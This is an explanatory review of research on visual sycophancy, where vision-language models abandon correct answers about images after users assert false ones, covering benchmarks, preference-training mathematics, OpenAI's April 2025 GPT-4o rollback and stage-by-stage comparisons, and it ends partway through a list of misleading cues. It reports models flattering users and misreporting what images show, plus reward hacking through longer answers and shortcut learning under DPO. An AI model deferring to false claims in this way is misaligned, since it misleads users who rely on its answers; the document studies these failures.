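# Whether visual sycophancy comes from preference training or from language priors

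## Deference to false claims about images, and the explanations for it

Visual sycophancy is the tendency of a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to give up a correct answer about an image because the user asserts a false one. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a boy and ask what colour his shirt is. The model correctly answers that it is blue, but when the user says the shirt is red, the model apologises and agrees. The question about the shirt comes from *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which compares how models behave when they receive a picture and when they receive a written description of it. The user's reply is invented for illustration, but experiments with object counts, clock faces and pathology slides produce the same kind of reversal.

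The two main explanations are that training on instructions and human ratings taught vision-language models to agree with users, and that image evidence has only a weak influence inside the models, so the text determines the answer. A third possibility is that models revise their answers in response to any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. Each explanation places the cause at a different stage of the model's development.

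### How developers build and train these models

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts vision-language models into four overlapping families by training method. Most open models in sycophancy studies belong to the family that starts from an existing language model, such as Meta's Llama, and learns a mapping between it and an image encoder. This usually takes less computation than training text and image components from scratch.

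The image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. CLIP, a well-known encoder, learned from 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors. A connector then translates the encoder's output into the vector format the language model uses for words. LLaVA, an open model that appears in many of these studies, uses a small feed-forward network as its connector, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a module called a Q-Former, which condenses the picture into a small number of image tokens (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024, *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*). In these models, the language model processes image and text tokens together and predicts the answer one token at a time, so the picture and the user's words both influence the same prediction and can conflict.

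Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model to reproduce suitable responses to example requests, without using ratings. Preference training follows, and raises the probability of responses preferred by people or by a reward model that imitates their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to score well with such a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.

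Open models learn to use images after text pretraining, and Pi and colleagues point out that this phase is shorter and uses far fewer examples. They suspect that this makes the models less confident about images than about text. Some developers attach the image encoder to a language model that has already been instruction-tuned, so these systems may never have had a pure base model with vision.

### Measuring deference

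The usual test compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to the same question with a claim added. Li and colleagues' benchmark, MM-SY, follows this design and has 150 questions for each of ten simple types of visual question. The model first chooses among four options, and the user then asks it to switch to a wrong one.

Two ratios summarise the outcome:

- flip rate = questions the model answers correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly after a false claim, divided by all questions it answers correctly when asked neutrally;
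- correction rate = questions the model first gets wrong and then gets right when the user supplies the right answer, divided by all questions it first gets wrong.

Pi and colleagues use "sycophancy rate" for the ratio defined here as the flip rate, and "flip rate" for any change of answer, including changes for the better. The correction rate matters because a model can have a low flip rate just by resisting any change to its answers. A high correction rate can also result from accepting whatever the user says. On MM-SY, LLaVA-1.5 gave up 94.6% of its correct answers and accepted 98.6% of the corrections it received, so it adopted the user's answer almost regardless of whether it was true.

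More capable models defer less to false claims about images, but they still do it. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tests five models on 2,003 questions about 751 images, many of them deliberately hard, with camouflaged animals, confusing perspectives or visual puzzles. Each model gets every question in a neutral form, with a true hint and with a false hint. In one example, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B both count three soccer players in a picture, then change the count to two when the prompt suggests two. Across the whole set, false hints cut accuracy from 48% to 28% for Janus-Pro, from 65% to 50% for Qwen-VL-Max, and from 71% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

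Rahman and colleagues also report how often a false hint turned a correct answer into a wrong one, as a share of all questions. Dividing by each model's neutral accuracy gives approximate flip rates of 48% for Janus-Pro, 26% for Qwen-VL-Max and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-5 figures need caution because its accuracies under false hints match its neutral accuracies to two decimal places in every image category, which looks more like a copying error than a result. Qwen-VL-Max solved 43% of the puzzles when asked neutrally, 100% with a true hint and 3% with a false one, so the hint almost entirely determined its answers on pictures it could make little sense of.

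The behaviour persists in reasoning models from 2026, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Talked Out of the Truth* on clock reading, pathology images, mathematical figures and questions about social stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it first answered correctly, then asked them again with one of five kinds of pressure toward a particular wrong answer. When the question and pressure came in a single prompt, the models adopted the wrong answer in 17.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 59.6% (Mistral Small 4) of cases, averaged over the kinds of pressure. The rate was 40.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Several of these are their developers' smaller models, so the rates may not carry over to the largest systems. The ranking is also less certain because the models differ in which questions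 they first answered correctly.

A bare statement of the wrong answer produced the most deference, at an average rate of 57.9%, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and about 24% for an expression of strong personal conviction. The bare statement still had the highest rate when Islam and colleagues reworded the prompts. If deference came mainly from a tendency to satisfy insistent users, one would expect conviction to have more effect. The models may instead treat a bare statement as information, although the experiment does not test that explanation against others.

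"Visual sycophancy" also has two other meanings in the literature, and figures from those studies should not be compared with flip rates. Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Visual Sycophancy in Multimodal Models*, rendered multiple-choice questions as images and marked one option in advance, for instance with a filled-in bubble and coloured text. Gemini 1.5 Flash shifted toward the marked option by 30 to 45 percentage points. The misleading cue is in the image and the model trusts the image too much, which is nearly the opposite of accepting a user's false description. The study still shows that image input can strongly affect some models' answers. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, use the term for models that recognise an image is blank and answer anyway. Their tests include no user pressure, and they say that they do not mean approval-seeking.

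### What the explanations claim

The training explanation attributes this deference to what developers rewarded. If the example responses in instruction tuning tend to accept the user's premise, or if raters prefer agreeable replies, training will make the model more likely to agree even when it could have answered correctly. On this view, a model can have good information about a shirt's color and still call it red because the user did.

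Another explanation is that the model gets only weak evidence from the image, a problem that begins before preference training. The language model was pretrained on a large amount of text and no images, and the encoder and connector may give it only weak or incomplete information about the image. That information can still determine the answer to a neutral question, because nothing in the prompt contradicts it, but a confident false claim in the prompt outweighs it.

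The third explanation is in-context updating. Language models routinely adjust their predictions to information in the prompt, including false claims. If this explains the deference, models need not treat users differently from other sources, and a caption, a retrieved document or a remark from another program would move the answer about as much as a remark from the user.

Discussions of the second explanation often use "language bias" for three different things. A model may perceive poorly, so that the colour of the shirt never reaches the language model in usable form. It may have a language prior, which is an expectation about what is typical, learned from text statistics, such as that bananas are yellow. Or it may give heavy weight to text in the prompt, whatever its content. All three favour words over images, but they need different fixes. Better perception will not help a model that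 already perceives the shirt's colour and defers to the prompt anyway. Correcting the model's expectations will not help when the claim in the prompt is as typical as the truth, as with a boy's shirt that is equally likely to be red or blue.

### A small model of one decision

A piece of arithmetic makes the difference between these causes clearer. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities in this form. Take the log-odds of the true answer over the claimed one, that is, the natural logarithm of the probability of "blue" divided by the probability of "red". A positive value means that the model favours the truth. A negative value means that it favours the claim, which is also how Li and colleagues define sycophancy in their benchmark. Suppose that three terms add up to it:

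log-odds = image evidence + prior − weight on the claim

Image evidence is how strongly the picture supports the true answer after passing through the encoder and connector. The prior is how strongly expectations learned from text support the true answer. The weight on the claim is how strongly the user's statement pushes the model toward the false answer.

Suppose the image evidence for a blue shirt is 2 in log-odds and the prior is 0, since red and blue shirts are about equally common. Asked neutrally, the model answers "blue" with a probability of about 88%. If the user claims the shirt is red and that claim has a weight of 3, the log-odds become 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. The probability of "blue" falls to about 27%, so the model will probably defer. Either doubling the image evidence to 4 or cutting the claim's weight to 1 raises the log-odds to +1, which makes "blue" the more likely answer again.

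The same arithmetic explains why the flip rate and the correction rate tend to move together. Giving claims more weight makes the model abandon more right answers when the claim is false and correct more wrong answers when it is true. A repair that only lowers this weight must therefore make the model less willing to accept valid corrections. Strengthening the image evidence need not have this effect.

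A single reversal is weak evidence about the three terms. A model with image evidence of 0.5, a prior of 1.5 and a claim weight of 3 has the same log-odds as the model in the case above, 2 before the claim and −1 after it. The two models give identical answers with identical probabilities, although one of them hardly uses the picture. An experimenter has to change the picture to tell them apart, for instance by blanking it. The size of the claim's weight also doesn't identify its origin, because a weight of 3 could come from preference training, instruction tuning or habits already present after pretraining. Only a comparison of the model at different stages of training can separate these.

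The same ambiguity appears in real systems. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, gave four instruction-tuned models a chest X-ray with a radiology report that did not match it, and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model ever chose "contradicts". Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell matched from mismatched pairs somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models may have detected the conflict without reporting it (concealment), which would mean that the image evidence was solid but the claim outweighed it. Or they may never have resolved the conflict (uncertainty), which would mean that the image evidence was close to zero.

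To decide between the readings, Eldagla and colleagues ran further tests on one of the models, InternVL2-8B. While it generated answers, they added to its activations the direction that separates mismatched from matched pairs. The model still never answered "contradicts", but its "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. When they removed the "inconclusive" option, the model chose "contradicts" in at most 3.0% of mismatched pairs, against 1.3% of matched ones. They conclude that the failure is due to uncertainty. The evidence is weak in places, because it covers one medical domain, the two LLaVA models returned unusable output in 26% to 79% of mismatched cases, and the researchers did not check whether the models can read such X-rays at all. But the design suits the question, because it tests whether the answer changes when the model's activations or the answer options are changed.

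The illustration also shows why the shares of deference attributed to each cause need not add up to 100%. If a hundred questions all have log-odds of 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, adding 2 to the image evidence removes every case of deference, so a team that does this may attribute 100% of the problem to weak vision. Taking 2 off the weight on the claim also removes every case, so another team may attribute 100% to training. The shares can also add up to 0%. If the image evidence is 1 and the claim weight is 4, the log-odds are −3, and either repair alone raises them only to −1. Each team then reports that its cause explains nothing, although the two repairs together raise the log-odds to +1.

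Real models probably don't simply add three separate terms. Pi and colleagues found that attention to image tokens dropped more sharply than attention to text tokens when the prompt included a user's opinion. A user's claim may therefore weaken the image evidence as well as oppose it. If so, the terms interact, and it is even harder to tell how much each contributes to the deference.

### What each explanation predicts

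The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the model, the picture or the source of the claim. The table lists these predictions for each cause acting alone. It separates weak image evidence from expectations based on text because the two lead to different predictions for unusual pictures.

| Test | Training taught agreement | Weak image evidence | Expectations learned from text | In-context updating |
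|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before tuning | Little deference; it rises with instruction tuning or preference training | Deference already present | Deference already present when the claim sounds typical | Deference already present |
| Degraded image | Little change while the neutral answer stays correct | Clear rise | Rise mainly for typical-sounding claims | Some rise, as the claim meets less opposition |
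| Image replaced by a text description | About the same deference | Sharp fall | Fall, since the text states the fact outright | Some deference remains, as two texts now conflict |
| Same claim from a caption, document or other program | Less deference than to a user | About the same | About the same | About the same, perhaps varying with the source's apparent reliability |
| Atypical image, such as a blue banana | No special effect | No special effect if the image is equally clear | Much more deference when the false claim is the typical one | Little effect beyond the plausibility of the claim |

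Degrading the image is the least informative of these tests, because weaker visual evidence makes deference more likely under either explanation. If a model flips more often on blurred images, that counts against only the extreme version of the training explanation, in which the model agrees regardless of the evidence. Comparing base and tuned models tests the effect of training most directly, but base models follow a question-and-answer format poorly, which may explain a low flip rate in them. Changing the source of the claim separates deference to users from general updating, though a model that learned in training to accept users' corrections might also defer to any other text in its prompt.

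Atypical images isolate the effect of the prior more cleanly. Suppose that, in log-odds, the image evidence is worth 3, the user's claim 2, and the expectation that bananas are yellow 2. If a user calls a yellow banana blue, the log-odds of the correct answer are 3 + 2 − 2 = +3, and the model keeps its answer. If a user calls a blue-painted banana yellow, they are 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model accepts the false claim, although the image is just as clear and the user just as insistent.

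## How training on human preferences can reward agreement

Preference training can explain visual sycophancy only if agreeing with a false claim earns more reward than correcting it, and if training on that reward makes the model agree more often. The mathematics of both steps is fairly simple, and researchers have measured both in text-only models, but there is much less evidence for models that process images.

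### From comparisons to a reward model

Raters see a prompt x and two responses to it, and choose the better one. The developer then fits the reward model, which assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

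Fitting adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The difference in reward between two responses is therefore the modelled log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second.

Rater bias affects the fitted rewards. Suppose a user says that a blue shirt is red, and one response agrees while the other corrects the user. If raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time, its fitted reward will be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than that of the correction. The reward is a single number that combines everything raters liked about a response, including both friendliness and accuracy.

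In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) discuss why raters might lean towards agreement. A rater may find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive without believing the user's claim. A rater may also share the user's mistake and so choose the response that matches their own belief. Shapira et al. conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

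### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

The next step in RLHF trains the model, usually called the policy, to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The policy π maximises

average reward of its responses − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, usually an instruction-tuned one. The KL divergence measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of optimisation. This problem has an exact solution:

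π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution multiplies every difference in reward by β and adds it to the log-odds between the two responses. Suppose the model agreed with the false claim about the shirt 20% of the time before preference training, and agreement has a reward advantage of 0.41. With β = 1, it will agree 27% of the time. With β = 5, it will agree 65% of the time, which is more often than the raters chose agreement. In the earlier illustration's terms, preference training has added β × 0.41 to the weight on the claim.

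DPO reaches the same place without a reward model. Rearranging the solution above expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities: r(x, y) equals (1/β) × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels out of any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

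average of −ln σ( (1/β) × [ln(π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)) − ln(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x))] )

Papers on DPO usually write β for what is 1/β here. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. With unlimited data and a 60/40 split among raters, the loss is lowest at the same probabilities as in the RLHF example, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the bias.

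The example has only two responses, but real models can agree or disagree in many ways, and raters like some of these better than others. Shapira and colleagues count a response as sycophantic if it endorses a false stance in the prompt. They prove that, in general, the rate of such responses rises under RLHF exactly when, among the starting model's responses, the sycophantic ones have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the rest. Under weak optimisation, this amounts to comparing average rewards. Under strong optimisation, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a few very well-rated agreeable answers can push the model towards agreement even if corrections earn more on average.

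Raters can choose agreement more often than not without producing such a reward gap. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. For example, if one agreeing response is compared with ten equally common corrections, raters might prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time but to the tenth, which is excellent, only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1, and weak optimisation reduces deference. Raters with a mild preference for agreement can therefore still train a model to correct users, provided that some of the corrections are very good.

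When the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee the direction of the effect only if the bias exceeds a margin that depends on how badly the model fits. The proofs also assume unlimited comparison data and an exact optimum, which real training runs don't have.

The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. For a given reward gap, it is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement, so a model that already corrects the claim almost every time hardly moves. In the shirt example with β = 5, a model that starts at 1% agreement ends at about 7%, while one that starts at 20% ends at 65%. The theory's paper did not test what this implies for images. A model with strong image evidence starts near zero, so the same biased raters shift it little, while a model that barely registers the shirt's colour starts closer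 to 50% and shifts a lot. Preference training may therefore increase sycophancy most when image evidence is weak, in which case the two main explanations would describe parts of one process.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on text questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N responses to each prompt and the one with the highest reward is kept, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicted. The reward favoured correction on most prompts,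 which limits how much deference these reward models could explain on their own. However, a model tuned with reinforcement learning deferred more than its instruction-tuned predecessor across all the prompts taken together.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false claim. In the shirt example, the smallest sufficient penalty equals the reward gap, 0.41, and returns agreement to 20%. Agreement would not fall further, because the method only stops preference training from adding deference and leaves whatever the model had before. The penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement, and for images, someone must first establish that the claim is false. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it.

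### What raters and reward models chose

The theory requires raters or reward models to favour agreement at least some of the time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in the data behind the AI company Anthropic's assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human comparisons and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these labels. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

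All else being equal, responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability. By the arithmetic above, a small advantage is enough to matter if optimisation is strong, but a competing advantage for truthful answers grows by the same factor.

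In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared responses to a user who states one. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing agreeable response above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually got the higher score, but the agreeable response still did 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction over the agreeable response, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were judging responses to someone else's misconception.

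The 95% figure needs some caution because the comparison was uneven. The plain corrections gave no reasons, while each agreeable response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar preference model. The figure is therefore evidence of how well a persuasive, sycophantic model could succeed, more than of what raters usually see.

Stronger optimisation had mixed effects in the same study. As reinforcement learning progressed, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on arguments that the user said they liked or disliked, and it more often repeated a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. But best-of-N sampling with the same preference model made another Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised training probably contribute as well.

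*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim about the data further. It re-examines three collections of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences in favor of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement with a correct user is harmless unless the model generalizes from those cases to agreeing with false claims, which this kind of data analysis can't detect.

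### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

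A reward that combines several signals can start to favour agreement over correction when their weights change, even if no signal gets worse. Suppose the main signal favours correcting the user by 0.5 and the thumbs signal favours agreement by 0.4. With all the weight on the main signal, the reward favours correction by 0.5. With 40% on the main signal and 60% on the thumbs signal, it favours agreement by 0.04 (0.24 − 0.20), and optimisation then enlarges that small advantage. Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the strongest bias.

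OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. A test based on what users like will probably miss a model's tendency to please them too much. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched it anyway.

The episode is limited evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the same update included several other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. It published no comparison with and without the thumbs signal. GPT-4o accepts images, but the post-mortem doesn't cover image tasks separately, so it can't show whether the update made the model more likely to accept a false description of a photograph.

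### What carries over to images

The formulas apply unchanged when the prompt includes a picture, but raters may behave differently because they can see it. A rater who sees the photograph is unlikely to share the user's belief that a blue shirt is red, so bias from shared false beliefs should mostly disappear. It may persist for pathology slides, crowded scenes or visual puzzles, where the rater can't easily check the answer, much as crowdworkers were less reliable on the harder misconceptions. Raters could still favour agreement because it seems polite, whether or not they can check the answer.

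Raters also follow instructions, which can put accuracy first. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They paid crowdworkers to compare 10,000 pairs of responses to image questions, at a cost of $3,000. Raters were told to pick the response with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the image or real-world knowledge does not support, and to consider helpfulness only when neither response contained any. Under these rules, a rater must choose an accurate response over one that agrees with the user that a blue shirt is red.

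This is one dataset, and other developers may instruct their raters differently. It also doesn't follow that the model will learn to resist false claims. The reward model gets direct evidence on this only from comparisons between a response that agrees with a false claim and one that corrects it. Sun and colleagues built their pairs by resampling the last response in existing conversations about images, not around false claims from users. On prompts with a false claim, the reward model therefore has to generalise from comparisons about other kinds of error.

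The reward model also has to interpret the image well enough to apply the rule. Sun and colleagues built theirs from the instruction-tuned model, which had poor visual grounding, and found in early experiments that it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. The policy could then earn reward with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. This is another way weak image evidence and preference training could combine. If the reward model cannot identify the colour of the shirt, it can only score the wording, and an agreeable tone may win even though every rater had put honesty first.

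Their remedy, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model extra text about the image, such as five human-written captions. It also penalises wrong answers to questions with a known answer and, separately, long responses. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show how far helpfulness and accuracy can come apart:

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (freedom from hallucination) |
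|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Higher is better on both benchmarks. Plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the general score by 7 points but did not change the hallucination score, even though the raters had been told to prioritize avoiding hallucination. Only the version with additional facts and penalties improved both. However, MMHal-Bench has just 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

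Neither score is a flip rate. MMHal-Bench comes closest to testing false claims with its questions about objects that aren't in the picture. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. The instruction-tuned model answers that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF replies that the image shows only a parked motorcycle and doesn't give enough information, then adds that the rider could be a man or a woman. This answer is more honest, but it doesn't quite tell the user that there is no rider.

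### Why the direction depends on the pairs

Preference pairs can also teach a model to defer to users when nobody has rewarded deference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies this in OLMo-3-7B, a text-only model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. In half of its DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response, so that the trained model would learn from the difference in quality. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

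Blank and colleagues measured this by asking 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly, then challenging the answers, for example by demanding that the model admit its mistake. Before DPO, OLMo gave up about 12% of its correct answers. After DPO on these pairs alone, it gave up 35%. When the researchers kept the same prompts and responses but swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

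The pairs themselves showed a slight bias against agreeing with the user. An automated judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset, in many small differences between how the two models write. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the deference.

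This is hard to reconcile with the simple account that raters like agreement and the model learns to supply it. It fits DPO well enough, since the loss rewards any difference between chosen and rejected responses, including differences that no rater noticed. Training on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase. Across 15 models that the researchers trained with different pairs of response-writers, the ratio between the two writers' deference rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result (R² = 0.76). For another open model, Tülu 3, a GPT-based judge picked the responses from a mixed pool of models, and the official DPO stage lowered deference slightly.

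The evidence comes from text questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If the same effect occurs with images, pairing a strong vision-language model with a weak one could pass on the strong model's deference along with its better visual ability, provided the strong model is the more deferential of the two. In the image benchmarks described earlier, the more capable models often deferred less, and in those cases the same method would reduce deference.

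Preference pairs that seem well designed for images can also fail. Hong and Quan used DPO to try to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from answering questions about blank images. They trained it on 3,087 pairs in which the preferred response came from the model with the full image and the rejected one from the model with a blank image. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but their "blind shortcut rate" rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They interpret this as the model learning to reproduce the wording of the preferred answers without relying more on the picture. This is possible because preference training acts on the text the model produces, whether or not that text is based on the image. Other researchers have built pairs specifically to reduce deference to users, with better results in some cases.

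### The missing measurement

The most direct test for images would compare one vision-language model's flip rates immediately before and after ordinary preference training. Two limited literature searches found no such measurement, though an unpublished or differently labelled one may exist.

*How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers the nearest comparison. It introduces MAD-Bench, 850 image questions with a false premise, such as asking for the colour of a cat that isn't in the picture. GPT-4 judged whether each answer accepted the premise, and it matched human judgment on 97% of a sample of 500. LLaVA-1.5 avoided being misled on 10.42% of the questions, and LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained with human feedback, on 15.15%. GPT-4V, a commercial system that OpenAI also trained with human feedback, reached 75.02%.

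The difference of almost 5 points is only weak evidence against the idea that preference training makes models more deferential. Qian and colleagues did not test the model from which Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF, and LLaVA-1.5 differs from LLaVA-RLHF in its instruction-tuning data as well as in preference training. LRV-V1 scored 14.33% after supervised tuning on examples of misleading questions, so similar gains are possible without preference training. The benchmark also builds the false claim into the question without first checking whether the model can answer a neutral version, so a model may fail because it perceives the image poorly rather than because it gives up a correct answer.

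## Where deference appears between the base model and the finished assistant

Preference training can explain only the deference it adds, since pretraining and instruction tuning come first and either could also make a model defer. Several groups have therefore tested models, almost always text-only ones, at successive stages of training. They agree that models already defer after instruction tuning but disagree about base models, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in their test methods.

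### How supervised examples can teach agreement

Instruction tuning uses no ratings, so nothing in it explicitly rewards a pleasant answer over an accurate one. The developer collects example requests x with responses y and makes those responses more probable by minimising

average of −ln π(y | x)

With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the model gives each response as often as it appears in the examples. The model therefore picks up any pattern in the examples, including ones the developer didn't intend.

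One such regularity is that users are usually right. If the question "What is the man in the red shirt holding?" always appears with a picture of a man in a red shirt, a model that checks the shirt before answering will give the same responses and have the same loss as a model that assumes the user is right. Instruction tuning therefore does not favor checking if no example contains a false premise.

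The earlier illustration shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose shirts are equally often red and blue, and users in the examples state the colour correctly a fraction t of the time. The statement "it's red" then favours red over blue by odds of t to 1 − t, so a model that fits the examples perfectly gives the claim a weight of ln(t / (1 − t)). If users are right 95% of the time, the weight is about 2.9, which is close to the 3 assumed earlier and enough to outweigh image evidence of 2. If they are right 70% of the time, the weight is about 0.85 and the image evidence outweighs the claim. If they are always right, nothing in the examples limits the weight.

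When users are right 95% of the time, deferring to them is a reasonable guess, because image evidence with log-odds of 2 is wrong about 12% of the time. The model fails when users make false claims more often than they did in its training examples. Real tuning is messier, but the arithmetic shows that a model can learn to agree with users from the data, without anyone preferring agreement.

The obvious remedy is to include false premises in the tuning data. LRV-Instruction, a dataset for tuning vision-language models, does this with "negative instructions" that the image contradicts. LRV-V1's small lead over LLaVA-1.5 in Qian and colleagues' test is only weak evidence that this works.

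Instruction tuning may also make it harder for a model to tell an opinion from a command. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that tuning data may contain nothing that distinguishes the two. A model that has learned to do what the user's message asks might then treat "I think it's red" as a request to answer "red".

A model can also learn deference from another company's model. Developers often take their example responses from an existing assistant, and if preference training taught that assistant to apologise and change its answer, the new model will learn to do the same. Deference would then appear at the supervised stage even though preference training of a different model had caused it. Comparing the stages of a single model shows when deference appeared in that model, but it can't rule out this cause.

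### Early tests of base models

The first tests were about opinions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions from users who had described their own views. According to a summary by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither added to this agreement nor removed it. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no such agreement. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

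Wei and colleagues used three of these opinion tests, on philosophy, politics and research in natural language processing. They compared Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, with Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. Larger models repeated the user's view more often, and instruction tuning made models do so more at every size. Flan-PaLM's tuning involved no human preferences, so this is early evidence that supervised examples alone can make a model agree with users more.

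These questions have no correct answer, so the scores measure how often a model echoes the user rather than how often it gives up something it knows. A person might also reasonably adjust their answer to a political question depending on who is asking. Tests on factual questions come closer to the blue shirt example.

### Five model families and seven cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and tuned versions of five text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5. "Tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, which can include preference training. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without one of seven misleading cues:

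- the user suggests a wrong answer;
- the prompt contains an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer;
- the prompt contains a true but irrelevant fact that points to a wrong answer;
- the prompt gives example questions with wrong answers;
- in the example questions, a superficial feature goes with a particular answer, such as the word "squares" at the end of the question;
- the example questions follow a misleading pattern of hindsight bias;
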